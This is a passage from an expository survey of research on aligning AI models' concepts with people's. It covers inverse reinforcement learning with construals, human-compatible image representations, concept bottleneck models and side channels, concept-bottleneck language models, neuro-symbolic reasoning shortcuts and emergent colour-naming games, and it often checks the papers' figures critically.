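*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's rewards from their actions. In the paper's example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An algorithm that assumes she knows every route will infer that she prefers fast food.

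The standard method uses Bayes' rule to infer Alice's rewards *R* from her path ζ. The alternative infers *R* together with her construal, a simplified picture *T̃* of where she can go:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\,P(R, \tilde{T})$$

An example with invented figures shows what this changes. Suppose Alice makes three trips. On two, she can reach the bakery only through the unlocked building, and she goes to the restaurant. On the third, the bakery is open to the street, and she goes there. If she thinks she can reach both places, she picks her preferred one 95 percent of the time. If she thinks she can reach only the restaurant, she always goes there.

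One observer assumes she knows about the building. The probability of these trips is then 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.002, if she prefers the bakery and 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.045, if she prefers the restaurant. If both preferences were equally likely beforehand, this observer now gives the bakery a 5 percent chance of being her favourite. Another observer allows an even chance that she doesn't know about the building. If she doesn't know, the trips have a probability of 0.95 if she prefers the bakery and 0.05 if she prefers the restaurant. Taking into account all four combinations of preference and knowledge, the second observer gives the bakery a chance of about 91 percent.

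Rane and colleagues simulated the problem in three mazes, where passages through some walls stood in for unlocked buildings. When a simulated walker used the passages, both methods inferred its preferences equally well. When a walker ignored the passages and could reach its favourite goal in only one maze, the standard method confidently inferred the wrong preference, while the joint method inferred the right one.

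They also give an upper limit on the gap in performance that results from ignoring a person's construal:

$$\text{gap} \leq \frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}\,D}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here γ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to one now, *R*<sub>max</sub> is the size of the largest possible reward, and *D* measures how far the person's picture of the task differs from the real one. *D* is the largest sum, for any single step, of the differences between the pictured and real probabilities of where that step leads. The limit is of little use for these mazes, although they describe it as tight. A single overlooked passage brings *D* to its maximum of 2. With *R*<sub>max</sub> = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is then 180, but no two policies could differ by more than 20. The simulations are better evidence that the problem is real.

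Rane and colleagues tested whether people make the same mistake as the standard method by showing 100 participants replays of the walkers' paths. Participants judged whether each walker knew about the passages and which goal it preferred. In three of the four scenarios, 98 or 99 percent identified the preferred goal, compared with 70 percent in the scenario that resembles Alice's. Participants' judgements correlated with the joint method at .97 and with the standard method at .76, but each correlation rests on only four scenarios.

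The instructions told participants that some walkers might not be paying attention to the passages, so the study does not show that people would think of this unprompted. No participant worked with an AI system. Alice's case is more about a missing fact than a missing concept, since she presumably knows what an unlocked building is. The mazes come closer to a difference in concepts, because some walkers treat passages and walls as the same kind of thing. The experiment makes it plausible that misreading someone's concepts leads to misreading their values, but it does not measure any harm to a team.

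### Learning from a model's examples

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts and laypeople worked with models that explained their predictions using named concepts. Some participants could correct the concepts and get a new prediction. Both the explanations and the corrections increased agreement between people and the model. Among experts, adding saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a prediction, made no significant difference. Agreement does not measure whether people made better decisions, however. It can rise simply because a correction makes the model's prediction match the person's, and the experts' overall score counts agreement with either the original or a later prediction.

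In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test by changing a network's representation and measuring how accurately people decided with its help. For each new picture, the network showed people the picture it measured as most similar from each of two categories, such as butterflies and moths. People then decided which category the new picture belonged to, without seeing the network's answer. If the network measures similarity differently from how people judge it, its examples may be useless to them.

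One version of the network learned only to classify pictures. The other also learned from people's judgements of which of two pictures looked more like a third. Its training combined two penalties:

$$\text{loss} = \lambda \times \text{classification loss} + (1-\lambda)\max(d^{+} - d^{-} + 1,\ 0)$$

Here *d*<sup>+</sup> is the distance from the third picture to the one people judged more similar to it, and *d*<sup>−</sup> is the distance to the other one. If these distances are 2 and 2.5, the second penalty is 0.5. It is zero only when the more similar picture is closer by at least 1. Liu and colleagues gave the two penalties equal weight by setting λ to 0.5. They collected 4,000 human judgements for the insects and 2,000 for chest X-rays, which people had to classify as normal or pneumonia. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

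| Source of the answer | Insects | X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| People with examples from the standard network | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| People with random examples from each category | 77.5 | 65.9 |
| People with examples from the network trained on human judgements | 95.3 | 79.1 |
| The standard network alone | 97.5 | 97.3 |

The standard network was almost always right about the insects, yet its examples helped people less than random ones. This is strong evidence that a mismatch between how people and a model judge similarity can harm people who rely on the model's examples. It doesn't show that a good match makes people working with AI do better than AI alone. Even with the best examples, laypeople were far less accurate on the X-rays than the network.

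It is less clear why the examples improved so much. Thirty people compared the two networks' examples from the category each network had predicted for an insect, and judged the retrained network's example closer to the new picture only 53 percent of the time. The predicted category was nearly always correct, so much of the gain probably came from less misleading examples of the wrong category. Using a simulated person and invented insects, Liu and colleagues checked that the human judgements were not just teaching the network the categories indirectly. Judgements that compared only members of one category were as useful as the full set, while judgements derived from the category labels made the simulated person less accurate.

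Liu and colleagues also tested a policy that shows the most similar picture from the category the network predicts and the least similar picture from the other category. Accuracy with the retrained network rose to 97.8 percent on insects and 90.0 percent on X-rays. However, this policy steers people towards the network's answer whether or not it is right, so team scores can improve through persuasion as well as understanding. Liu and colleagues don't recommend it.

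Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching*, studied teaching by example. Their 480 participants saw a grid of either blank squares or stick-figure dinosaurs and had to sort all the items into categories. A teacher program revealed one labelled item per category, choosing the one closest to the category's centre on its own grid. The researchers varied alignment by shuffling the items on the teacher's grid, so an item at the centre of a category for the teacher might be at its edge for the student.

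Students generally learned more from better-aligned teachers, though the relationship was uneven. When each category filled a column of the grid, the correlation between alignment and accuracy was .86 for dinosaurs and .59 for blank squares. Each correlation is based on six levels of alignment, and only the one for dinosaurs is statistically significant. Many participants seem not to have expected the categories to be arranged in columns.

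The paper claims that good alignment can make up for a teacher's mistakes, but this is based on students whose teachers made none. After the experiment, the researchers changed some of the answers that counted as correct and marked the students' work again. With four categories, a student who originally got 90 percent right would get about 55 percent after 40 percent of the answers were changed. Calculated this way, the results of a well-aligned teacher with an error rate of 40 percent were similar to those of a poorly aligned teacher who was always right. The calculation leaves out how people react to a teacher they find unreliable.

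In simulations, Sucholutsky and colleagues also let teachers adapt their examples to their class. This worked well with one student, but the benefit fell quickly as classes grew and students' representations became more varied. Marti and colleagues found that people's concepts of even common animals vary considerably, so a model fitted to average human judgements could face the same problem. Compared with giving every student the most accurate teacher, assigning teachers by alignment as well as accuracy raised average scores only from 37 to 38 percent in one simulated school and left them at 39 percent in another.

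### Predicting when a model will fail

People can make good use of a fallible adviser if they know when to distrust it. Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, had 703 people predict the outcome of a card game and give their own confidence before and after seeing the AI's confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), which reuses the data, explains that three groups had the same AI but saw different selections of cards. This changed how well the AI's confidence fitted people's own. Roughly, the two fit well when an outcome becomes more likely as either the person or the AI becomes more confident in it. People had more to gain from the advice when the fit was better.

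People who use a language model have to judge from a few answers what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 such judgements, using questions from 79 tasks. Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they left it unchanged. The researchers trained a model to predict when people would revise their estimates, and used it to estimate which questions people would entrust to various language models.

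Larger models did better on these questions when the penalty for mistakes was small. When the penalty was large, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse, because a few good answers made people overconfident. An example from the paper, with invented figures, shows how this can happen. One model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is usually easier. Someone who has seen the second model solve hard calculus problems may well trust it with all three. Suppose there are ten questions of each type, and a right answer earns one point while a wrong one loses three. The first model, used only for arithmetic, scores 10. The second gains 20 points and loses 30, for a total of −10, even though it can answer everything the first can and more.

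The losses are estimates because no participant handed any work to a model. Newer models have also long since surpassed the ones tested, so the results don't establish that today's models fail in equally surprising places.

An earlier paper, *Beyond Accuracy* (2019) by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, examined how teams depend on people's mental models of an AI's errors. It focused on the error boundary, which separates the cases an AI gets right from those it gets wrong. Participants decided whether to accept an AI's recommendations, while the researchers varied how simple and how consistent its errors were. Both properties affected how well people learned when to override the AI and how well the team performed. A simple boundary is easiest to learn if it follows a concept people already have. People can use a rule like "it fails on X-rays of children", but failures that follow an unnamed direction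 in an embedding space may seem random to them. This is a plausible link between mismatched representations and misplaced trust, but none of these experiments tests it.

### What the researchers changed

Researchers can attribute harm to a model's internal representation only if they change that representation and keep as much else as possible the same, which few of the studies did.

| Study | What differed between conditions | Type of change |
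|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Whether a network also learned from human similarity judgements | Internal representation |
| Sucholutsky and colleagues | The arrangement of items on the teacher's grid | A stand-in for a representation, with no neural network |
| Rane and colleagues | Whether an algorithm allowed for overlooked passages | The algorithm's assumptions about people |
| Jones and colleagues | Who the partners were and how the models wrote | Behaviour |
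| Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez | The cards people saw | Fit between people's confidence and the AI's |
| Vafa and colleagues | The questions and answers people saw | Behaviour |

The evidence that matching a network's representation to people's judgements helps its users therefore comes mainly from two image tasks and one small type of network. AligNet would allow a larger test. Researchers could choose an original model and a retrained version with similar accuracy, give people the same kinds of explanations or examples from each, and compare their decisions.

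### When differences help

*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) argues that AI models should complement people instead of imitating them, because a partner who thinks exactly as you do has little to add.

Suppose a doctor and a model are each right in 80 percent of cases. If they make the same mistakes, working together cannot help. If they never make a mistake on the same case, they are both right in 60 percent of cases and disagree in the other 40 percent, where one of them is always right. The team could in principle reach 100 percent accuracy, but if the doctor settles disagreements by tossing a coin, accuracy stays at 80 percent. If the doctor settles three quarters of them correctly, accuracy rises to 90 percent. The doctor needs some way of telling who is right to benefit from the difference in their errors.

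In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Teams fell short of that standard on decision tasks and did relatively better at creating content. Working together tended to improve results when people alone were better than the AI alone, and to worsen them when the AI was better. This pattern would arise if people often overruled a better adviser, whether or not they shared its concepts, so the meta-analysis doesn't show how much of the loss comes from mismatched representations.

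Differences in skill can be useful even when neither partner understands how the other works. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,234 people made advertisements with another person or with an AI agent. Teams with an AI produced 50 percent more advertisements per worker and better text, while pairs of people produced better images. Teams with an AI did best when their messages kept to the task and worse when the messages were more personal.

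The differences that help a team are mostly in knowledge, skill or the cases each partner gets wrong. Differences in what words refer to, or in which examples count as similar, are more likely to hinder it, because people use words and examples to find out what their partner knows. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the standard network got almost every answer right, but the examples it chose did not convey this knowledge to people.

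*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025) shows mathematically that an assistant can help a person even when its preferences differ from theirs. For example, an assistant might pick two options from a list for someone who sometimes chooses the worse one, especially when the two are close in value. An assistant that shares the person's preferences offers the best and second-best options, which are easy to confuse. One that ranks the worst option second offers the best and the worst, which are easier to tell apart, so the person is more likely to choose the best. This works only if the shortlist still includes the best option.

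An AI's inaccurate confidence can be useful for training people. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices estimated the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, a type of immature cell. They practised with an AI's probabilities and then worked without them. Practising with probabilities that did not match the AI's real accuracy could improve the novices' calibration, which is how well their stated probabilities matched how often they were right. The mismatch did not block communication, since the novices and the AI used the same scale for the same question.

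A system can also combine similarity with difference. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) switches between a model that agrees with people's judgement and one that makes up for their weaknesses. The reasoning is that people lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure, and then ignore it when they need it. The paper reports team accuracy up to 9 percent higher than with a standard model trained only to be accurate, although each of the two specialised models is less accurate than the standard one. An obvious risk in medicine is that the model may agree with a doctor who is confident of the wrong diagnosis, just when a second opinion would have been most useful.

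## How symbolic methods attach names to a model's internals

AligNet and similar retraining methods bring a model's similarity judgments closer to people's, but they don't name any part of the model. A user who disagrees with a retrained model still can't tell it which concept it got wrong. Symbolic methods try to name the model's parts by tying words, logical variables or ontology entries to what the network computes.

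In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue that AI systems need symbols to communicate with people even if they don't need them to reason. Without shared symbols, people would have to learn to read a model's internal representations, or the two sides would have to exchange raw data such as pictures, videos and demonstrations, which takes too much mental effort when the message is easy to put into words. A person can tell a delivery robot to avoid wet floors in one sentence, but might have to compare many videos of its routes to convey the same rule. Demonstrations still suit skills that people find hard to describe, so Kambhampati and colleagues want symbols to supplement raw data rather than replace it.

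They also insist that the symbols be ones people already use, because abstractions a system develops for its own efficiency may mean nothing to its users. If a system has useful concepts that people lack, it would have to teach people those concepts, much as Schut and colleagues tried to teach AlphaZero's chess concepts.

One of the paper's case studies is a system that explains why it chose its plan over the one its user expected. The user supplies a list of concepts with positive and negative examples of each, and the system learns to recognise the concepts from these examples. It then looks for an unmet condition that it can state in those concepts, for example that the robot must be holding the key to open the door. If it finds none, it infers that its vocabulary may lack a concept. The paper sets out a research programme and reports no test of whether such explanations help people.

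In this design, the symbols are separate from the mechanism that makes the decision, so an explanation can be clear but wrong about how the decision was made. A concept bottleneck model reduces this risk by making the decision from the named concepts.

### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea for deep networks. One part of the model, *g*, turns an input *x* into a score for each concept on a fixed list. Another part, *f*, computes the answer from those scores alone:

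$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

For knee X-rays, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer is the severity of arthritis. Experts supply the list of concepts, and every training picture needs labels for both the concepts and the answer.

A person can correct such a model by switching a concept on or off, whereas in an ordinary network nobody would know which numbers to change. Suppose, with invented weights, that a model of this kind tells Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows by adding 2 points for a striped chest and 1 for a white throat, then subtracting 1.5. The logistic function turns the total into the probability of a Savannah sparrow. In one photograph the model detects the white throat but misses the stripes, so the total is −0.5, the probability is 38 percent and the answer is Le Conte's. A person who can see the stripes switches that concept on, which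 raises the total to 1.5 and the probability to 82 percent, and the answer changes to Savannah.

Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways: independently, with *f* trained on the true concept labels; in sequence, with *g* trained first and *f* then trained on its predictions; and jointly. The table compares the results with those of a standard network. Lower is better in both columns.

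| Model | Knee severity, typical error on a scale from 0 to 3 | Bird species, percent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5 |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on knees, but it lowered accuracy on birds by between 2 and 7 percentage points. A likely reason is that radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the severity grade, so those concepts leave out little that matters. The 112 bird attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, may not capture everything that distinguishes the 200 species.

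Training with the concepts also made them easier to read from the model. Koh and colleagues' probes got about 9 percent of the bird attributes wrong in a standard network, while the bottleneck models got 3 percent wrong. The bottleneck also made models somewhat less reliant on backgrounds, the problem in the example of the wolf in the snow. In one test, each species had its own type of background during training and a different one afterwards. The standard network then got 63 percent of the birds wrong, and the joint bottleneck got 48 percent wrong. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the background is a weaker clue to the attribute than to the species.

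Correcting two concepts per knee X-ray cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The researchers copied the corrections from the dataset's true values, without a radiologist, which assumes that the person correcting the model makes no mistakes. In a joint model trained with too little weight on the concepts, supplying the true values made the answers slightly worse.

### What people do with the concepts

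Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested the idea on 705 people. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and another tried to tell the two sparrow species apart. Each person saw ten items, of which the model got eight right. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
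|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Answer only | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and concepts that people could correct | 83 | 83 |

Overall, participants did not do significantly better with either concept version than with the answer alone. The paper bases its claim that correctable concepts can work better than an unexplained answer on the sparrow task, after excluding the 35 percent of participants who never changed a concept. The rest were 86 percent accurate, but they may just have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding such participants made no difference in the email task. This makes motivation a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because extra effort may help more when the task is to look closely at a bird.

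The concepts did help with emails that the model misjudged. People who saw the concepts but could not change them got 68 percent of these emails right, while people who saw only the model's answer got 55 percent right.

People corrected the model more selectively when the concepts were easy to see. For sparrows, they changed 33 percent of the wrong concepts and 5 percent of the right ones. For emails, where the concepts included "time pressure" and "operational tone", the figures were 22 and 9 percent. Even with visible features, people left about two-thirds of the wrong concepts uncorrected, whereas Koh and colleagues simulated perfect corrections.

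### Incomplete lists and side channels

Li and Huai (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* that labelling concepts takes expert knowledge and labour. Language models can produce the labels more easily but less reliably, so Li and Huai measure the uncertainty of each label and account for it in training. However, better labels cannot help if the list of concepts lacks one that the task requires.

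Koh and colleagues suggested a side channel, a direct connection from the input to the answer that carries whatever the concepts leave out. The danger is that the model will use it for everything. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this by replacing the side channel's signal with one that doesn't depend on the input. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of *N* answers that stay the same:

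$$\text{SIS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i = \bar{y}_i]$$

Here *y* is the normal answer and *ȳ* is the answer without the side channel's information. If 600 of 1,000 answers stay the same, the score is 0.6. The paper gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 58 to 62 percent for this case, but its formula yields about 56 to 64 percent. When there are only two possible answers, many will stay the same by chance, so a score of 0.6 would mean heavy reliance on the side channel.

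Models trained only for accuracy relied substantially on their side channels, even when adding pairs of handwritten digits, where the named concepts (the digits) are all a model needs to find the sum. Debot and Marra therefore added a penalty for answers that change when the side channel is off. In a test on whether celebrities looked young, a model with the penalty was right 84.75 percent of the time, compared with 84.94 percent for one without it. The penalised model gave most weight to named concepts such as grey hair, while the other relied heavily on unnamed numbers. The penalty also made models respond more to corrections.

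It cannot fix a model whose final step is too simple. A linear *f* can only add up weighted concepts, so it cannot detect when exactly one of two concepts is present. Such models used the side channel to carry combinations of concepts, and they lost much of their accuracy on digit sums when the penalty prevented this.

The alternative is to add the missing concept, but someone first has to notice that it is missing. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the two poles. The traveller expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But going below the surface of a round Earth shortens both, and the traveller cannot reconcile these two concepts without learning a third, depth.

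To detect such cases, Parisini and colleagues compare a bottleneck's known concepts with features that a second network finds without labels. Their similarity measure gives more weight to directions that affect the answer. Suppose two known concepts have a similarity of −0.6, and a hidden feature has similarities of −0.5 and −0.4 with them. The product of those two is +0.2, which has the opposite sign to −0.6, so the three are "frustrated", with a score of 0.2. In 50 simulations of a flat Earth and 50 of a round one, the round Earth scored significantly higher. The difference was not significant when the score ignored the task.

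The sign pattern alone does not prove a contradiction. Cats, dogs and horses exclude one another, so all three pairs could have negative similarities. A model with only cats and dogs on its list would then count as frustrated by horses, although nothing is odd about how the three concepts relate.

### Bottlenecks in language models

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, removed most of the human labelling. To classify reviews or news, they asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative reviews. They used another model to turn each concept and each text into an embedding, and took the dot product of the two as the concept's label for that text. They then trained a layer of 208 to 476 neurons, one per concept, to reproduce these labels, and a linear layer computed the class.

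This bottleneck classified 98.1 percent of Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 97.8 percent for an ordinary fine-tuned model. Its accuracy fell to 93.1 percent without a step that Sun and colleagues call concept correction, which sets a concept's label to zero whenever the concept belongs to a different class from the text. A positive review that complains about prices therefore gets a zero for "overpriced". Some of the gain from this step may come from concept labels that reveal the correct class rather than from better descriptions of the texts.

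People rated how well each neuron's name fitted the texts that activated it most, giving an average of 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for an earlier approach. But this test used only the easy cases, texts that strongly activate a neuron, so it would not reveal a neuron that ignores high prices in positive reviews. In another test, Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" neuron, and the model reclassified 2,726 reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79 percent of these reviews complained about prices.

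Writing text is harder, because no list of concepts covers everything a model might need to choose its next word. Sun and colleagues therefore placed unnamed neurons beside the named ones in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They trained a classifier to recover the concepts from the unnamed neurons, while training those neurons to make it fail. Switching on a named neuron then produced text of the intended kind in 76 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 21 to 69 percent without this adversarial training.

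The named concepts in this version were only the classes of each dataset, such as world, sport, business and technology for news. They can set the topic or tone, but the unnamed neurons presumably determine most of the wording. The quality of the text also fell somewhat. On Yelp, the generated reviews had a perplexity of 13.0, compared with 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3. Perplexity here measures how poorly another language model predicts the text.

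Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a language model, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, that lets users trace its outputs to concepts and strengthen or suppress those concepts. The company reports performance within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. According to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, the model splits its embeddings into about 33,000 concepts learned from labels, about 100,000 that it discovered itself, and a residual for the rest. The residual is a side channel too, so a score like Debot and Marra's would help show how much the model depends on the concepts.

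*Chat-CBM* (2025) keeps an image model's concepts but uses a language model, without further training, to make the final decision. On birds and other animals, it was more accurate than bottlenecks trained on the same concept labels. On datasets without human concept labels, it did worse than two rival methods when they could use all the training data. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) lets a language model learn its own concept dimensions at several layers instead of using a list of concepts. This saves labelling, but the dimensions have no names.

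### Learning concepts through a logical rule

Neuro-symbolic predictors also base their answers on named concepts, but a person writes the rule that connects the concepts to the answer. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, define a neuro-symbolic task by its inputs, concepts, possible answers and the prior knowledge that links the concepts to the answers. In a driving task, the inputs are dashcam pictures, the concepts include "pedestrian" and "red light", and the answer is whether to stop. The prior knowledge is the rule that the car must stop if either is present.

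The rule can take over much of the work that concept labels do in a bottleneck model. The standard demonstration comes from DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018. The system sees pictures of two handwritten digits and learns from their sum, without anyone telling it what either digit is. A neural network gives each picture a probability for each of the ten digits. A logic program contains the rule for addition, and the system adds up the probabilities of all pairs of digits that produce a given sum *s*:

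$$P(s) = \sum_{a+b=s} p_1(a)\,p_2(b)$$

Suppose the true sum is 3. For the first picture, the network gives probabilities of 0.8 to the digit 1 and 0.1 each to 0 and 2. For the second, it gives 0.2 to 1, 0.3 to 2 and 0.5 to 7. Two pairs with nonzero probability add up to 3. The first is 1 and 2, with a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the second is 2 and 1, with 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The probability of the correct sum is therefore 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.26.

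If the total is 3, the second picture shows a 2 with a probability of 0.24/0.26, or about 92 percent, and a 1 with a probability of about 8 percent. It cannot show a 7. Training raises the network's score for 2 and lowers its scores for 1 and 7, in proportion to the change in each probability (+0.62, −0.12 and −0.50). Early in training, the network's predictions are close to random, so most sums only weakly indicate how to adjust its scores. Sums of 0 and 18 are more useful because only one pair of digits produces each.

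After training, DeepProbLog got about 97 percent of the sums right, and its digit recogniser can be reused in a program with a different rule, such as multiplication. The programmer supplies the concepts and the rule, and the training examples are labelled only with their sums. In many other tasks, a model can fit the answers just as well while giving the concepts unintended meanings, a failure known as a reasoning shortcut.

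DeepProbLog needs no side channel for addition, because its rule can express what Debot and Marra's linear models could not. But the computation grows with the number of explanations, meaning the pairs of numbers that could produce a given sum. A sum of 9 has ten explanations with one-digit numbers, a sum of 99 has a hundred with two-digit numbers, and each further digit multiplies the count by ten.

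Fuzzy-logic systems need less computation because they avoid adding up all these cases. In Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez proposed in 2016, every statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Simple formulas combine these degrees, and training adjusts the network to make the rules as true as possible. However, the results do not always obey the laws of probability. For example, if a network gives "the light is red" a value of 0.5, "the light is red or it is not" should still have a probability of 1, but a common fuzzy formula for "or" gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

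Researchers have begun to apply this approach to language models. *CLMN* (2025) combines a concept-based language model with neural-symbolic reasoning, partly because bottlenecks often perform worse than the models they start from. Marconato and colleagues still list large language models among the field's extensions and open problems. It is easy to list the digits and write down the rule for addition, but nobody has a comparable rule for most of what people ask a chatbot.

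### Naming neurons with an ontology

Abhilekha Dalal, Pascal Hitzler and colleagues study what the neurons in an already trained network respond to. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) examines an image classifier that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and streets. For each neuron in one of the classifier's last layers, the researchers separated the photographs that activated it strongly from those that did not. People had already labelled the objects in these photographs, and the researchers linked the labels to an ontology of about two million classes from Wikipedia.

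A program then searched for a description that fits the objects in the first set of photographs but not those in the second. An invented example shows why the ontology matters. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to photographs of an oven and a table, a fridge and a chair, and a dishwasher and a lamp, but not to photographs of a table and a chair or a bed and a lamp. No object appears in all three photographs that activate the neuron, and "table" sorts only two of the five photographs correctly. In the ontology, however, ovens, fridges and dishwashers are kitchen appliances. The program can deduce that the first three photographs each contain a kitchen appliance and the other two do not, so "kitchen appliance" sorts all five correctly.

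A label found this way could fit the photographs by chance. Dalal and colleagues therefore searched Google Images for each proposed label and tested whether the new pictures activated the neuron more than pictures for other labels did. Only some of the neurons' labels passed this test.

A label can pass this test even if the neuron also responds to other things. A neuron that responds to nearly every kitchen appliance may also respond to filing cabinets, which would make its activity a poor sign that an appliance is present. *Error-Margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal et al., 2024) estimates how often a neuron responds to things outside its label. Like the chess probes, the labeling method also doesn't show that the classifier uses the neuron as its label suggests.

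This method takes its concepts from the ontology and doesn't require anyone to label the neurons, but someone has to label the objects in the photographs. Text seldom comes with such labels, which makes the method harder to apply to language models. To name the concepts that Steerling-8B discovered itself, Guide Labs compare each concept's embedding with the model's vocabulary and look at the words with the highest weights. This needs no labelled data, but it gives a list of associated words instead of a defined place in a hierarchy. *Gated Concept Adapters* cites another way to use ontologies with language models, from 2025 work by Bidusa and Markovitch. They insert a layer of concepts into the model and can use an ontology to choose them.

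### Agreeing on names through interaction

Using a fixed list means assuming that somebody knows in advance which concepts the two sides should share. *Coordinating Perceptually Grounded Categories through Language* (Luc Steels and Tony Belpaeme, 2005) explored how agents could arrive at shared concepts without such a list. The simulated agents started without colour categories or colour words and developed both by playing a guessing game.

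In each round, two agents see the same few colours. The speaker privately picks one, finds a category that separates it from the others and says the word for that category, inventing one if necessary. The hearer guesses which colour the speaker means, and the speaker then reveals the answer. If the guess is right, both agents strengthen the link between the word and the category. After a failure, they weaken the link they used, and the hearer adjusts its category to fit the colour the speaker meant.

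In a simplified version with invented numbers, the colours lie on a line from 0 to 100. The speaker means the colour at 40, and the other colour is at 70. The speaker uses "bolu" for a category centred on 30, so 40 is the better match. The hearer's category for "bolu" is centred on 60, so the hearer wrongly points to 70. After seeing the right answer, the hearer moves its centre halfway towards 40, to 50. When it hears "bolu" now, it picks the colour at 40, which is 10 away from the new centre, while 70 is 20 away.

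Over many games, both the agents' words and their categories became more alike. Agents that learned to tell colours apart without communicating also developed workable categories, but these matched one another less closely. The game therefore shapes both how agents group colours and what their words refer to. Nobody supplies the concepts, and the only label needed is a gesture towards the intended colour. However, the agents communicated only with one another, so nothing tied their categories to those of any human language.

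Large language models have since played similar games, including the reference games that Jones and colleagues studied. Unlike Steels and Belpaeme's agents, a prompted model keeps the same parameters throughout the game. It can pick up a partner's word, but the word does not change its categories, and the agreement is lost when the conversation ends. Kambhampati and colleagues want more lasting changes, made by a system that detects when it lacks a word, asks the user for examples and corrects its understanding of the words it has. The system would need to decide whose corrections to keep, since two users may well mean different things by the same word.

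## Why a named concept can still carry the wrong meaning

A neuro-symbolic model contains a variable called "pedestrian" because a programmer put that word in a rule. Training then adjusts the network until the rule gives the right answers, which it can sometimes do even when the variable does not detect pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues survey the reasoning shortcuts that can result.

### Twenty-seven ways to be right

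In one driving task, a car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the training pictures cover all four combinations of the two, and each is labelled with whether the car must stop, but nobody has labelled the pedestrians or the lights. For each combination, the network outputs whether it has detected a pedestrian and whether it has detected a red light, and the rule then determines whether the car must stop.

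| What is there | Right answer | Reports that give this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both |
| Red light only | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both |
| Both | Stop | Pedestrian only, red light only, or both |

If the network always gives the same report for the same situation, there are 4⁴ = 256 ways to assign reports to situations. Of these, 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 get every answer right. One is the intended assignment and the other 26 are shortcuts. More pictures of the same four situations would not rule out any of the shortcuts. If no training picture shows a pedestrian and a red light together, the network may report anything in that case, and the number of assignments that get every training answer right rises to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36.

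The survey's general formula counts the shortcuts in the same way:

$$\text{shortcuts} = \sum_{\alpha} \mathbf{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the data}\big] - 1$$

Here *g* is a true situation, α assigns a report to it, and β is the rule. The sum counts every assignment the network can learn that keeps all the answers right, and the final −1 excludes the intended assignment.

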